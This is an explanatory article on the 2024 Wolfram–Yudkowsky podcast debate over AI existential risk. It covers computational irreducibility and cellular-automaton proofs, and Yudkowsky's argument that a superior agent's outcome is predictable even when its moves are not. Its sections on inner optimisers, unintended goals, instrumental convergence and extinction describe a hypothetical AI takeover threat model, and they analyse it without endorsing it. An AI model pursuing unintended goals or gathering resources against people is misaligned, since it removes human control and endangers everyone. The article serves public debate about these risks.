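# The 2024 Wolfram–Yudkowsky debate on computational irreducibility, machine wanting and AI existential risk

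## What was the exchange between Wolfram and Yudkowsky, and what did each bring to it?

On 11 November 2024 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*, a conversation of 4 hours 18 minutes about whether advanced AI will kill everyone ("X-risk" is short for existential risk). Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, argued that systems much more capable than people would end up pursuing goals nobody meant to give them, and that humanity would not survive. Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, accepted that there were some risks but questioned whether AI systems must come to pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky fears. He also returned repeatedly to computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome much faster than running it. Wolfram argued that if AI systems have this property, it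 limits how far anyone can predict or control them.

Tim Scarfe runs Machine Learning Street Talk, which covers AI, cognitive science, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, and Keith Duggar appears on it regularly. The programme presented the episode as a discussion and Yudkowsky afterwards called it a conversation, but many listeners called it a debate. The episode page lists 29 timed chapters and links to show notes with a transcription, references, a summary and selected quotations. New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), a blog post from the next day, reprints the chapter list and confirms that a full transcription exists.

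This account relies on three listeners' records rather than the recording or the published transcript. Quotations from the first hour come from an AI-generated transcript, excerpted in an essay on the forum LessWrong whose long title begins *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms*. Summaries of the other three hours come from a second LessWrong post, *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, and from notes that a listener called Tenobrus posted while listening, which Mowshowitz (2024) reprinted in part in *AI #90: The Wall*. Tenobrus reports Wolfram saying that caring about humanity seems almost spiritual and unscientific, but leaves out the words that lead into the remark in the transcript, "Viscerally, I agree with you", which change the tone a good deal. The notes on the later hours probably omit similar context, and they are not a reliable record of his exact words.

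### The two speakers

Stephen Wolfram is the founder and chief executive of Wolfram Research. Walker, in *Stephen Wolfram — Constructing the Computational Paradigm*, introduces him as the creator of Mathematica, a program for technical computing, and Wolfram Alpha, which computes answers to questions. He also wrote *A New Kind of Science* (2002), a long book on what very simple programs do when they run for many steps. Its main finding is that some of them behave in very complex ways. He argues from this that physical, biological and mental processes are all computations.

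He had applied that view to AI before he met Yudkowsky on the programme. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram (2023) asked how far AI will go, what it will be able to do, and how people will fit in, questions that ChatGPT had made urgent. He warned at the start that any answer would be incomplete, partly because computational irreducibility limits attempts to predict how such a history unfolds. He therefore came to the conversation with a general theory of computation and a published doubt about forecasts, but without a forecast that AI would turn out safe.

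Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to MIRI (2025), the institute worked from 2000 to about 2022 mainly on technical research meant to let people build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. It has since turned to warning the public that the race to build such systems is heading for disaster. In a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted in November 2024, Yudkowsky summarized MIRI's message: "If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies." His published position had hardened in the same direction. In 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for a moratorium on further large training runs, though he thought it unlikely that governments would agree to one. He did not expect researchers to solve the safety problem during a pause of a few years, and put more hope in finding ways to make people smarter.

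Yudkowsky makes a definite prediction about one class of machines, while Wolfram holds a general thesis about how little people can predict, so their positions do not directly conflict. Wolfram's thesis would undermine the prediction only if computational irreducibility made the outcome Yudkowsky foresees unpredictable. Even then, it would not show that AI is safe, because people who cannot predict what a machine will do cannot rule out harm.

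### The terms of the argument

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Yudkowsky dislikes the phrase "AI risk" because "risk" suggests something that may well not happen, and he thinks that on the present course catastrophe will happen. According to MIRI's newsletter of 6 February 2025, he objects that people would not speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were on a straight course for Earth.

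Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Yudkowsky thinks that companies are on the way to building superintelligence without having solved alignment.

The way engineers make modern AI systems helps explain why alignment should be hard. They set up a neural network rather than writing out the system's behaviour rule by rule. The network is in effect a very long formula. Numbers representing text or an image, for example, go in, pass through many layers of multiplication, addition and other simple operations, and come out as an answer. The formula contains adjustable values called weights, many billions of them in large systems. The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless.

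Training improves the weights by gradient descent. The network processes an example, and a program expresses as a single number how far the answer was from the desired one. That number is the error. Calculus then gives the slope of the error for every weight, which is to say how fast the error would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and the cycle starts again with new examples. For a single weight *w*, with error *E* and a step size *η* that the engineers choose, the rule is

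new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (slope of *E* at the old *w*).

A network with one weight can illustrate gradient descent. Suppose the network multiplies its input by *w*, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error there is −16, so with a step size of 0.05, *w* rises by 0.8 to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the error falls to 5.76. Another step takes *w* to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07. Further steps bring *w* arbitrarily close to 3, where the error is zero.

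A language model goes through the same cycle with text. The network assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next, and the error is large when it gave a low probability to what actually came next. Later stages of training also adjust the weights, but they use other measures of success, such as people's ratings of whole answers.

In its basic form, the training procedure scores the network's answer but not how the network arrived at it. The one-weight network has a single best setting. With billions of weights, many settings fit the training examples about equally well but can behave differently on inputs that the training never covered. Yudkowsky's fear of unintended goals starts from this possibility. Wolfram had seen something like it. According to Tenobrus's notes, he said that he had recently looked more closely at machine learning and found that trained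 systems tend to reach their objective in surprising and incomprehensible ways. The two agreed that training can produce such unexpected results, but they disagreed about whether these should be called goals and how dangerous they would be.

### The course of the conversation

The talk opens with what optimising systems can do and reaches irreducibility within seven minutes. Up to 0:20, the two discussed whether people can say much in advance about a system more intelligent than themselves. Wolfram also doubted that "more intelligent" refers to a single quantity. He said that he had "never really believed in" *g*, the index of general intelligence that psychologists proposed for humans, since he finds himself smart at some things and dumb at others. That is a fair point about comparing two people with different strengths, but it is a weaker objection to superintelligence as defined above,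 because a system that beats people at nearly every task would score higher on almost any index. The idea of such a system did not seem to alarm him. New Savanna reports that he has long been used to facing computers smarter than he is and regards the universe as smarter than he is too.

From 0:20 to 0:54, Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussed whether it would matter if AI systems succeeded humanity, and who or what has the kind of consciousness that makes an outcome good or bad. Wolfram asked whether only something with the design of a human brain can be conscious. Yudkowsky answered, "I don't say that", and Wolfram asked where the boundary was, then. In the excerpts from *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms*, Wolfram also describes a possible future in which a person's thread of consciousness moves gradually from the brain into a backup AI, and the brain then fails. He asks whether Yudkowsky would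 say this outcome preserves what is worth having or destroys it. Much of this half hour was about ethics, which Wolfram said "is not a scientific field".

The next part of the discussion, up to 1:28, went furthest from AI. Wolfram and Yudkowsky argued over persuasion, mathematical truth and quantum mechanics. The underlying question was whether there is one truth that humans and machines would both have to recognise. Wolfram's argument about physics was still relevant to AI. According to *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, he argued that people partly construct their concept of space, that a mind thinking a million times faster might not construct it, and that an AI could therefore have a physics that is alien to us but valid. He added that the AI would still appear to human observers to follow human physics. The listener thought this last point settled the practical question,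 and that seems right, because if the AI's actions show up in the human description of the world, people can ask within that description whether those actions kill them.

Between 1:28 and 2:09 they discussed motivation, disputing whether "the machine wants something" states a fact about the machine or only describes it in human terms. Early on, they discussed the difference between predicting and acting. Wolfram pressed for an exact scenario of extinction, probably at this point, judging by the order of Tenobrus's notes. Yudkowsky declined to say whether GPT-7, GPT-14 or some other future model would cause it, and argued that a system trained only to predict the next piece of text can acquire aims beyond prediction. They then spent more than twenty minutes on two ways of explaining behaviour, by the end that a system works towards or by the mechanism that produces it. Yudkowsky was glad of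 this part, writing afterwards that he seldom gets the chance to explain exactly what it means to say that something is trying for a goal.

Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussed machine learning for forty minutes, from 2:09 to 2:50. Wolfram, going by the chapter titles, described a trained network as an assembly of computational components, and the two argued over whether anyone could predict such a network well enough to call it safe. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a listener's response, credits Wolfram with the useful idea that small accidental quirks in a learned system could lead to unwanted behaviour later.

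After 2:50 the talk turned from how a system works to what it aims at. For half an hour, they discussed whether people could specify a goal that stays harmless when a very capable system pursues it. Wolfram recast this as a question about the whole space of possible goals. He asked whether, if training gives an AI at least one goal that nobody intended, such a goal is lethal on average. His intuition was the opposite of Yudkowsky's. He compared possible goals to the possible shapes of mollusc shells, each of which finds some place in its environment.

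The longest part, from 3:19 to 4:13, concerned inner optimisers, which are trained systems that search for ways to reach a goal that may differ from the goal of their training. Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussed whether training would produce such systems and whether these would wipe people out. The extinction argument starts at 3:34 and is the longest chapter, at 22 minutes. Comparisons with biological systems come next, followed by a few minutes on how other experts rate the danger.

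Only about five minutes remained for economics, the spread of the technology and closing remarks. According to MIRI, Wolfram said he was not yet convinced that AI development will cause extinction but thought he could be. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* paraphrases him as also advising Yudkowsky to firm up his back-of-envelope calculations, because the two men did not share the same intuitions.

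## What is computational irreducibility, and how well established is it?

Wolfram's doubts about forecasting AI go back to his work on cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that a fixed local rule updates step by step. The simplest have a single row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, from 111 down to 000, and a rule assigns a next colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram calls these rules elementary and numbers each one by reading the eight colours it assigns, in that order, as a binary number.

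### One rule with a shortcut, one without a known shortcut

Rule 90 makes a cell black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. In symbols, new cell = left XOR right, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its two inputs differ. From a single black cell, the first five rows are:

```
        1
      1 0 1
    1 0 0 0 1
  1 0 1 0 1 0 1
1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
```

XOR is addition that keeps only whether the total is odd or even. Each cell therefore adds the two cells diagonally above it, as in Pascal's triangle, and the picture is Pascal's triangle with 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, spaced out by white cells. Call the starting row 0. In row *t*, the cell *x* places to the right of the centre is

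C(*t*, (*t* + *x*)/2) modulo 2

if *t* + *x* is even, and white otherwise. C(*n*, *k*) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. By an old theorem of number theory it is odd exactly when *n* has a binary 1 in every place where *k* has one. To find a cell in row one million, one can compare two binary numbers of at most 20 digits instead of filling in a million rows. The centre column is easier still. C(2*m*, *m*) is even for every *m* above zero, so the column stays white for ever after the start.

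Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated: new cell = left XOR (centre OR right), where OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1. From the same start it produces:

```
        1
      1 1 1
    1 1 0 0 1
  1 1 0 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The three cells above the middle cell of the third row are 1, 1, 1. Centre OR right is 1, and XORing that with the left cell, also 1, gives 0. The middle column starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues without any visible pattern. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) reports that its first billion cells include 500,025,038 black and 499,974,962 white. Nobody has found a formula like the one for Rule 90. The obvious way to get the *n*th cell is to run the rule, which takes a number of cell updates that grows as *n*².

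### Making the idea precise

Wolfram set out the general claim in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985). Physicists often save work by finding a formula that gives a system's later state without tracing each step. He argued that such a formula has to use a more sophisticated computation than the system performs. But some systems are universal computers, meaning that they can carry out any computation if given a suitable starting state. No computation is more sophisticated than that, so no general method can predict what these systems do without tracing each step. He called this computational irreducibility and suggested that it may be the normal case in physics.

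The 1985 paper also states the claim in terms of running time. A question about a cell's colour after *t* steps consists of the rule, the starting pattern and the digits of *t*, so asking about step 1,000,000 takes only seven digits for *t*. For a simple rule, finding the answer takes about as long as reading the question. Wolfram concluded that if the automaton is a universal computer, the work grows in proportion to *t* itself, and so exponentially in the number of digits.

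Part of this has solid backing. The time hierarchy theorem, a standard result in computer science, guarantees that some problems solvable in a given time have no appreciably faster solution. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) uses it to show that a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and can run any program, cannot be sped up by more than a factor of about log² *n*. A general shortcut would speed up every program the machine runs, including those that have no faster version. This limit applies to the machine's programs as a whole, not to each one, so some are still easy to predict, such as a program that prints zeros for ever.

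Zwirn and Delahaye wanted a definition that would apply to a particular rule. It doesn't work to call a rule irreducible if the only way to reach row *n* is to compute every earlier row, because a program could compute slightly altered rows and correct the last one. That program would never write down the true earlier rows, but it wouldn't be a shortcut.

Their definition allows for such detours. Let *T*(*n*) be the time that the most efficient step-by-step simulation needs to reach row *n*. A program *approximates* the simulation if, on its way to row *n*, it writes down intermediate results *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on in order, and a fixed second program can turn each *r*ᵢ into the true row *i* in time *F*(*i*). As *n* grows, *F*(*n*) must become negligible compared with *T*(*n*)/*n*, the average time per simulated step. A rule is computationally irreducible if every program that computes all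 its rows approximates the simulation in this sense.

It follows that no program is faster than the simulation by more than a constant factor. Any program that computes the rows of an irreducible rule approximates the simulation, so inserting the conversion at every stage gives a program that writes down all the true rows. The conversions add only a negligible fraction of *T*(*n*) to the running time. The new program is a full simulation, so it needs at least about *T*(*n*), and the original program must have needed about as much.

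The digits of π show that skipping the earlier steps of a computation is different from speeding it up. According to Wolfram, people assumed until the 1990s that nobody could compute the *n*th digit without computing the earlier ones. Simon Plouffe found a way to do so in 1995, but the effort still grows at least in proportion to *n*. The usual short definition of irreducibility, that no method is much faster than running the process, restricts only speed, while Zwirn and Delahaye's definition also restricts the route a method can take.

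Both versions concern one program that has to work for every *n*. The question is trivial for a single outcome, because the fastest program just prints the answer. Zwirn and Delahaye also left open whether any explicit process meets their definition. They list Rules 30 and 110 as candidates, along with *n*! and the sequence of prime numbers, but prove none of them irreducible.

### Undecidability, chaos and randomness

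Irreducibility is easy to confuse with other obstacles to prediction, such as undecidability. A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Running an irreducible process for *n* steps still shows what happens at step *n*. Undecidability arises when the question has no time limit, such as whether a pattern will ever die out. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) gives an example for Rule 110, the question of whether a certain moving pattern, the F, will ever appear from a given starting segment.

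Chaos is sensitivity to the starting state, so small errors in measuring that state grow until the forecast is worthless. Irreducibility would remain even if one knew the starting state exactly. Rule 90 is chaotic in this sense but reducible. Changing one cell of its starting row produces a difference that spreads outwards forever, in the triangular pattern shown above, yet a sum of binomial coefficients gives every cell directly.

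A sequence is algorithmically random if no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. Rule 30's centre column looks patternless but is not random in this sense, because a few lines of code can print it to any length. Irreducibility is a different property, since it depends on how long programs take to run rather than on how short they are.

### The Principle of Computational Equivalence and what is proved

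Wolfram's broadest claim is the Principle of Computational Equivalence, the hypothesis that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. If it holds, irreducibility should be everywhere, because a predictor no more sophisticated than the process it studies cannot in general find the outcome faster than the process does. In his book, available on the Wolfram Science website, he writes that beyond the very simplest rules, behaviour "should quickly become as complex as it will ever be". He suspects that human trains of thought are often irreducible too. The principle is not a theorem, and it is hard to see how it could become one while "obviously simple" has no exact definition.

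The best evidence for it is Rule 110. A white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, a black cell turns white if both neighbours are black, and every other cell keeps its colour. Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that this rule is a universal computer. *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* gives the proof, which Cook worked out while assisting Wolfram on the book.

*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) divides Cook's proof into two results, both about cyclic tag systems. A cyclic tag system has a string of 0s and 1s and a list of shorter strings that it uses in rotation. At each step it deletes the first symbol of the main string and, if that symbol was a 1, adds the current list item to the end. Cook showed that some cyclic tag system can imitate a universal Turing machine. He then showed that Rule 110 can imitate such tag systems, using small patterns that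 travel across a regular background and interact when they meet.

The construction needs a carefully prepared starting row. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, describes it as a central pattern with one repeating pattern to its left and another to its right, which together encode the machine and its tape. The proof does not cover what Rule 110 does from a single black cell or from a typical row.

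Universality alone does not make prediction hard, either. Cook's original chain of imitations was exponentially slow, so Rule 110 might have needed an astronomical number of steps to reproduce a short computation. Anyone who wanted the result could then have skipped nearly all of those steps by running the short computation directly. *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) removed this exponential slowdown by showing that Rule 110 imitates Turing machines in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it needs grows only as a power of the number the Turing machine takes.

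Their main result is that predicting *t* steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer, doing one thing at a time, can solve in polynomial time. NC is the class of problems that parallel computers can solve far faster, in a time that grows as a power of the logarithm of the input's length, with a number of processors that grows polynomially. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P translates into it, so a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would put all of P into NC. Moore, in *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness*, illustrates the difficulty with a circuit of logic gates in which each level depends on the one before it in arbitrary ways, so it is hard to imagine how anyone could skip levels.

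For Rule 110, then, no parallel computer of reasonable size can predict a later row in logarithmic or nearly logarithmic time unless P = NC. Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, note that P = NC "is widely believed to be false", but this has not been proved. Smaller speedups might be possible even if P and NC differ. Moore allows in general for power-law speedups, which for an automaton might mean predicting *t* steps in a time proportional to the square root of *t*. Like Cook's theorem, the Rule 110 result concerns the hardest starting rows and does not show that most rows are hard.

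Even without assuming that P and NC differ, the time hierarchy theorem limits how quickly Rule 110 can be predicted. Because the rule can imitate other machines in polynomial time, no general method can answer every question about step *t* in a time that grows only as a power of the question's length, with *t* written in ordinary digits. Wolfram's exponential gap therefore holds for Rule 110 over all its starting states taken together. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a machine-learning paper, goes further and infers from the rule's universality that finding a cell in row *N* requires simulating every step in sequence, "without shortcuts". Neither universality nor P-completeness proves that every step must be simulated.

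The evidence is weaker beyond Rule 110. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram expects Rule 54 to turn out universal but does not prove it, and Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* lists the universality of Rule 30 as an unsolved problem. Wolfram offered that prize in 2007 for settling whether a particular very small Turing machine is universal, and within months it went to a proof that the machine is. He counts the result as strong further evidence for his principle. It is good evidence that very simple systems can be universal, but much weaker evidence about how often systems use that capacity when nobody has prepared their starting state.

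### The Rule 30 prizes

In October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the centre column of Rule 30: whether it ever becomes periodic, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether computing the *n*th cell takes an effort at least proportional to *n*. All three questions appear to have still been open in autumn 2026. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (September 2026) states that its result does not settle the question about periodicity. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (September 2026) states that its methods answer none of the three.

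Periodicity has seen the most progress. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic. Since new = left XOR (centre OR right), left = new XOR (centre OR right), so two neighbouring columns determine everything to their left. If both columns repeated, the whole left side would have to repeat as well, which is impossible when the pattern starts from a single cell. The argument also works for columns that are not adjacent, but no one has extended it to a single column. The September work on constant traces shows that the centre column cannot settle permanently on one colour, but no one has ruled out a repeating cycle of any length greater than one.

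*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports* tests for one kind of shortcut. Some sequences that never repeat are still easy to compute, because a machine with a few internal states can read the binary digits of *n* and output the *n*th term. The paper uses the first 131,072 cells of the centre column to show that any machine of this type that reads the digits from the right would need at least 8,191 states to generate the column, which rules out small machines but not larger ones.

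Theory supports the even split between black and white only for random starting rows. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that if fair coin tosses decide the starting row, every cell has an even chance of being black at every later step. But the same proof works for Rule 90, whose centre column from a single black cell is white at every step after the start, so it cannot establish an even split for Rule 30 from a single black cell. A billion cells of data do not prove an even split either. Wolfram describes a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then keeps one value for at least a million. He strongly suspects that Rule 30 does not do this.

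The question about effort comes closest to asking about irreducibility, but a "yes" would not rule out a shortcut. Running the rule takes about *n*² cell updates. A method that took about *n*^1.5 steps would be a real shortcut, yet the effort would still be "at least proportional to *n*". So Wolfram's best-known example of an irreducible process has no proof of irreducibility, and the prize does not quite require one.

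### Pockets of reducibility

An irreducible process can still have features that can be predicted with a shortcut. Wolfram calls these pockets of reducibility. In Rule 30, for example, the diagonals on the left of the pattern become periodic, and the boundary between order and disorder drifted left by about a quarter of a cell per step over the first 100,000 steps.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, searched for such features in all 256 elementary rules. They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and looked for a projection, a way of assigning each block a single colour, that throws some information away. A projection *P* succeeds if there is a coarse rule *B* that runs on the coloured blocks and always agrees with the original rule *A*:

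*P*(row after *N* × *t* steps of *A*) = row after *t* steps of *B*, starting from *P*(first row).

The match has to be exact for every starting row. One can then predict the coarse picture by running *B* on a shorter row for fewer steps, ignoring the details. For blocks of up to four cells, the two physicists tried every projection onto two colours (65,534 of them for blocks of four). They also used a search that merges as few block states as possible.

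Israeli and Goldenfeld succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image and colour-swapped versions. They do not know whether there is a deep reason for these failures, but suspect that their computers were too slow to find the right projection.

Their model of traffic, Rule 184, has a useful coarse description. A black cell is a car, and it moves one cell to the right whenever that cell is empty. The coarse rule groups cells into blocks of two and gives each block one of three colours, for no car, one car or two. It still follows the empty stretches, the flowing traffic and the jams, but loses a car's exact position within its block. Coarsening Rule 146, which looks random up close, loses more detail. If a block of three cells is coloured black only when all three are black, the coarse rule is Rule 128, in which black regions shrink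 at a steady rate. Small structures disappear, so two starting rows that differ only in those structures can diverge without limit under Rule 146 and still always give the same coarse picture.

Israeli and Goldenfeld had much less success with Rule 110. With blocks of twelve cells, they could merge away 1,131 of the 4,096 block states, but only by dropping distinctions that do not affect the rule's long-run behaviour, and the result was as complex as before. They also found a projection that makes Rule 110 perfectly predictable, by picking out a five-cell block that the rule can never produce. The only prediction is that this block never appears after the start, which they concede is trivial. The count of 240 does not distinguish trivial successes like this from useful ones.

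Rule 110 is also the only elementary rule for which Israeli and Goldenfeld could point to a proof of undecidability, which they use as a stand-in for irreducibility. They found a better example outside the elementary rules, in a universal automaton with 14 colours due to Albert and Culik. They filled the gaps in its rule table by having cells keep their current colour, then found a four-colour description in which nothing ever changes and which correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure. A system can therefore be undecidable in general and still have large-scale features that are easy to predict.

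Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of complexity in physics, since physicists seldom want every detail. That is a fair objection to anyone who infers from irreducibility that a system is unpredictable in every respect, though Wolfram did not quite infer that. He allows at the end of his 1985 paper that simpler computations may still answer some questions about irreducible systems, and he uses the term "superficial reducibility" in his book. Israeli and Goldenfeld answer that nobody has said where superficial reduction stops and true reduction begins. For Rule 110, leaving out blocks that can no longer occur cuts the rule table for blocks of 21 cells to about 3 per cent of its full size, and they do not know how far this continues. In an argument about AI, it matters whether the outcome people fear is a coarse feature that a simpler computation may predict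 or a detail that it leaves out.

### How far the general claim reaches

Wolfram's critics also question how common irreducibility is. The proofs depend on elaborate starting states that would hardly ever occur in nature. Wolfram saw this problem in 1985, calling the known constructions "arcane" and granting that hard problems would be rare if they occurred only there. He replied that scientists study many systems only by simulation or exhaustive search, and know few shortcuts for them. This is a reasonable ground for suspecting that irreducibility is common, but it is evidence only about the methods people have found so far. For example, the digits of π seemed to require computing in order until Plouffe's discovery.

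Another criticism is that irreducibility may depend on how one represents a problem, not just on the process itself. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work by Reisinger and colleagues in which this seems to be the case. If so, changing the description might sometimes make a hard prediction easy, as successful coarse-graining does.

Wolfram has the stronger case in one older dispute. In his note *Claims of non-universality*, he replies to people who thought they had proved that certain simple automata could not be universal. He says they assumed that computation must take a particular form, and that Rule 110 computes in a way that does not fit such assumptions. Cook's theorem supports him. Very simple rules can be as capable as any computer, but it is still a conjecture that most processes that look complicated are too.

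## Does irreducibility prevent anyone from foreseeing what a more intelligent AI would achieve?

Suppose Wolfram's conjecture is right, and advanced AI systems and most of the world around them are computationally irreducible. People then could not predict everything an AI will do, because that would take about as much computation as the AI itself performs. The AI could not predict everything that happens in the world either, so its extra intelligence might give it less power than Yudkowsky supposes. Wolfram's doubts draw on both limits. The second is a reason to worry less about safety, but the first is a reason to worry more, because an AI that people cannot fully predict is harder to trust.

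Machine Learning Street Talk's chapter titles show that the conversation returned to these matters several times: irreducibility and the limits of intelligence at 0:06, computational constraints on what AI can do at 1:28, and irreducibility and probabilistic prediction at 1:44. Wolfram had already applied the Principle of Computational Equivalence to machines in his March 2024 essay *Can AI Solve Science?* He argued that jumping ahead of a system would in a sense require being "infinitely smarter" than it, which the principle rules out for both people and AIs.

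This helps explain why Wolfram is calm about living with computers, and a universe, that are smarter than he is, an attitude New Savanna noted in the recording. If being smart means carrying out more computation than anyone can follow, a thunderstorm is already smart, and people live with thunderstorms. But Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to respond to every defence, as a chess opponent does and a storm does not.

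### Knowing the result but not the moves

Yudkowsky answers that one can foresee where a capable goal-pursuing system will end up without foreseeing its steps. He had made this argument in two blog posts in October 2008. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, written by a listener, complains that Wolfram spent much of the first hour raising points that Yudkowsky had covered at length back then.

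In *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. This confidence requires him to believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city. He doesn't need to know where the journey starts, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived elsewhere and took a completely different route. His belief about his friend lets him predict the destination but not the steps along the way, whereas an ordinary computational shortcut predicts both. For example, if a coin turns over once a minute, the same simple rule gives the face it shows after 37 minutes and after 100.

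In the same post, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays better than a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to predict different moves for the two. He answers that believing this means predicting that the final position will belong to the class in which Kasparov has won.

Chess ratings put numbers on such beliefs. The Elo system gives every player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score in a game is

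1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players expect 0.5 each. With a lead of 400 points the power of ten is 0.1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

The formula doesn't predict individual moves, which are much harder to forecast than the result. Even an observer good enough to guess four in five of the stronger player's moves would get all forty moves of a game right only about once in 7,500 games, assuming each guess succeeds or fails independently. Someone who can't play chess and knows only the two ratings can still forecast the result with some confidence.

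*Expected Creative Surprises*, the companion post, shows that the forecast of a game's result does not come from forecasts of single moves. Suppose Yudkowsky writes down, for any position, the probability he gives to each move that Kasparov might make. A computer then plays by drawing moves at random with those probabilities. Yudkowsky's forecast for each turn is the same for both players, yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. Kasparov plays an unlikely-looking move only when he has seen a good reason for it, while the computer plays such moves at random.

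A player should therefore worry when Kasparov surprises him but be encouraged when the computer does. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a later statement of the idea named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, makes the same comparison between the chess computer Deep Blue and a randomised copy of it. It adds an exception for very simple, closed games such as noughts and crosses, where people may already know the best play, so no opponent can surprise them by playing better.

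Yudkowsky points out that the gap between the two forecasts exists only because he is not logically omniscient. Someone who could trace every line of play would derive the result from the move probabilities. His argument therefore assumes something close to Wolfram's point that nobody can run through all the steps. Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) presents that unpredictability as a formal impossibility result for AI safety and opens by quoting Yudkowsky's line about creative unpredictability.

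Unpredictable moves do not by themselves favour anyone, so the forecast of who will win depends on the known difference in skill. A commenter under *Expected Creative Surprises* observed that an opponent who moves completely at random is also impossible to predict, yet one can be fairly sure of beating him.

In Wolfram's terms, the result of a chess game is a pocket of reducibility. Kasparov's thinking may well be irreducible, but people could still predict from his past games that he would probably win. The result is a coarse feature of the game, similar to those that coarse-graining finds in cellular automata, although the forecast is only probable. Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* maintains that every irreducible system has infinitely many such pockets. Irreducibility alone therefore cannot refute Yudkowsky's forecast. A commenter under *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*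 wondered whether the forecast depended on irreducibility at all. Yudkowsky still has to show that the fate of humanity is one of the predictable features.

### Where skill decides and where it does not

Chess gives him less help with that than it first seems to, because a rating is a summary of past results. The formula predicts the next game from those results rather than from a measure of intelligence. No AI has a record of contests with humanity for control of the future, so nobody can say how large its lead would be.

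A confident forecast of who will win needs a wide gap in ability. *Chess and Informatics* records that Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997. That is a score of 0.58, which the formula converts to a rating lead of about 60 points, too small to predict the winner of any single game with confidence. Yudkowsky assumes a wide gap because his forecast is about superintelligence. The assumption is reasonable for superintelligence but much less so for the systems that come just before it. It also leaves open how much a lead in intellectual tasks would help in a struggle that involves factories, armies and governments.

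Forecasting the outcome also requires knowing the agent's goal. The rules of chess rank the possible outcomes, and everyone knows that Kasparov wants to win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says he can predict the outcome because he knows and understands Kasparov's goals. How one can attribute a goal to a machine at all is a separate problem. But even if an AI plainly had one, people could infer nothing about their own fate from "it will get what it wants" until they knew what it wanted.

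*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the difficulty with a webcam pointed at the sky. Almost any system that becomes good at predicting what the webcam will show next will forecast blue, grey or black, and never plaid. Good predictors converge because they are all predicting the same sky. Systems that are equally good at steering can still pursue different outcomes, just as two equally good drivers can set out for different cities.

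Yudkowsky gets around this by predicting the means and leaving the goal open. In an example on Arbital, people find a giant alien machine. They could tell from its metal pipes and superconducting cables that it moves energy efficiently, without knowing what the energy is for. Similarly, people might foresee that an AI would gather resources whatever its final goal. This claim, called instrumental convergence, needs its own evidence. The chess example provides none, because a program that wins at chess takes its opponent's pieces but nothing outside the game.

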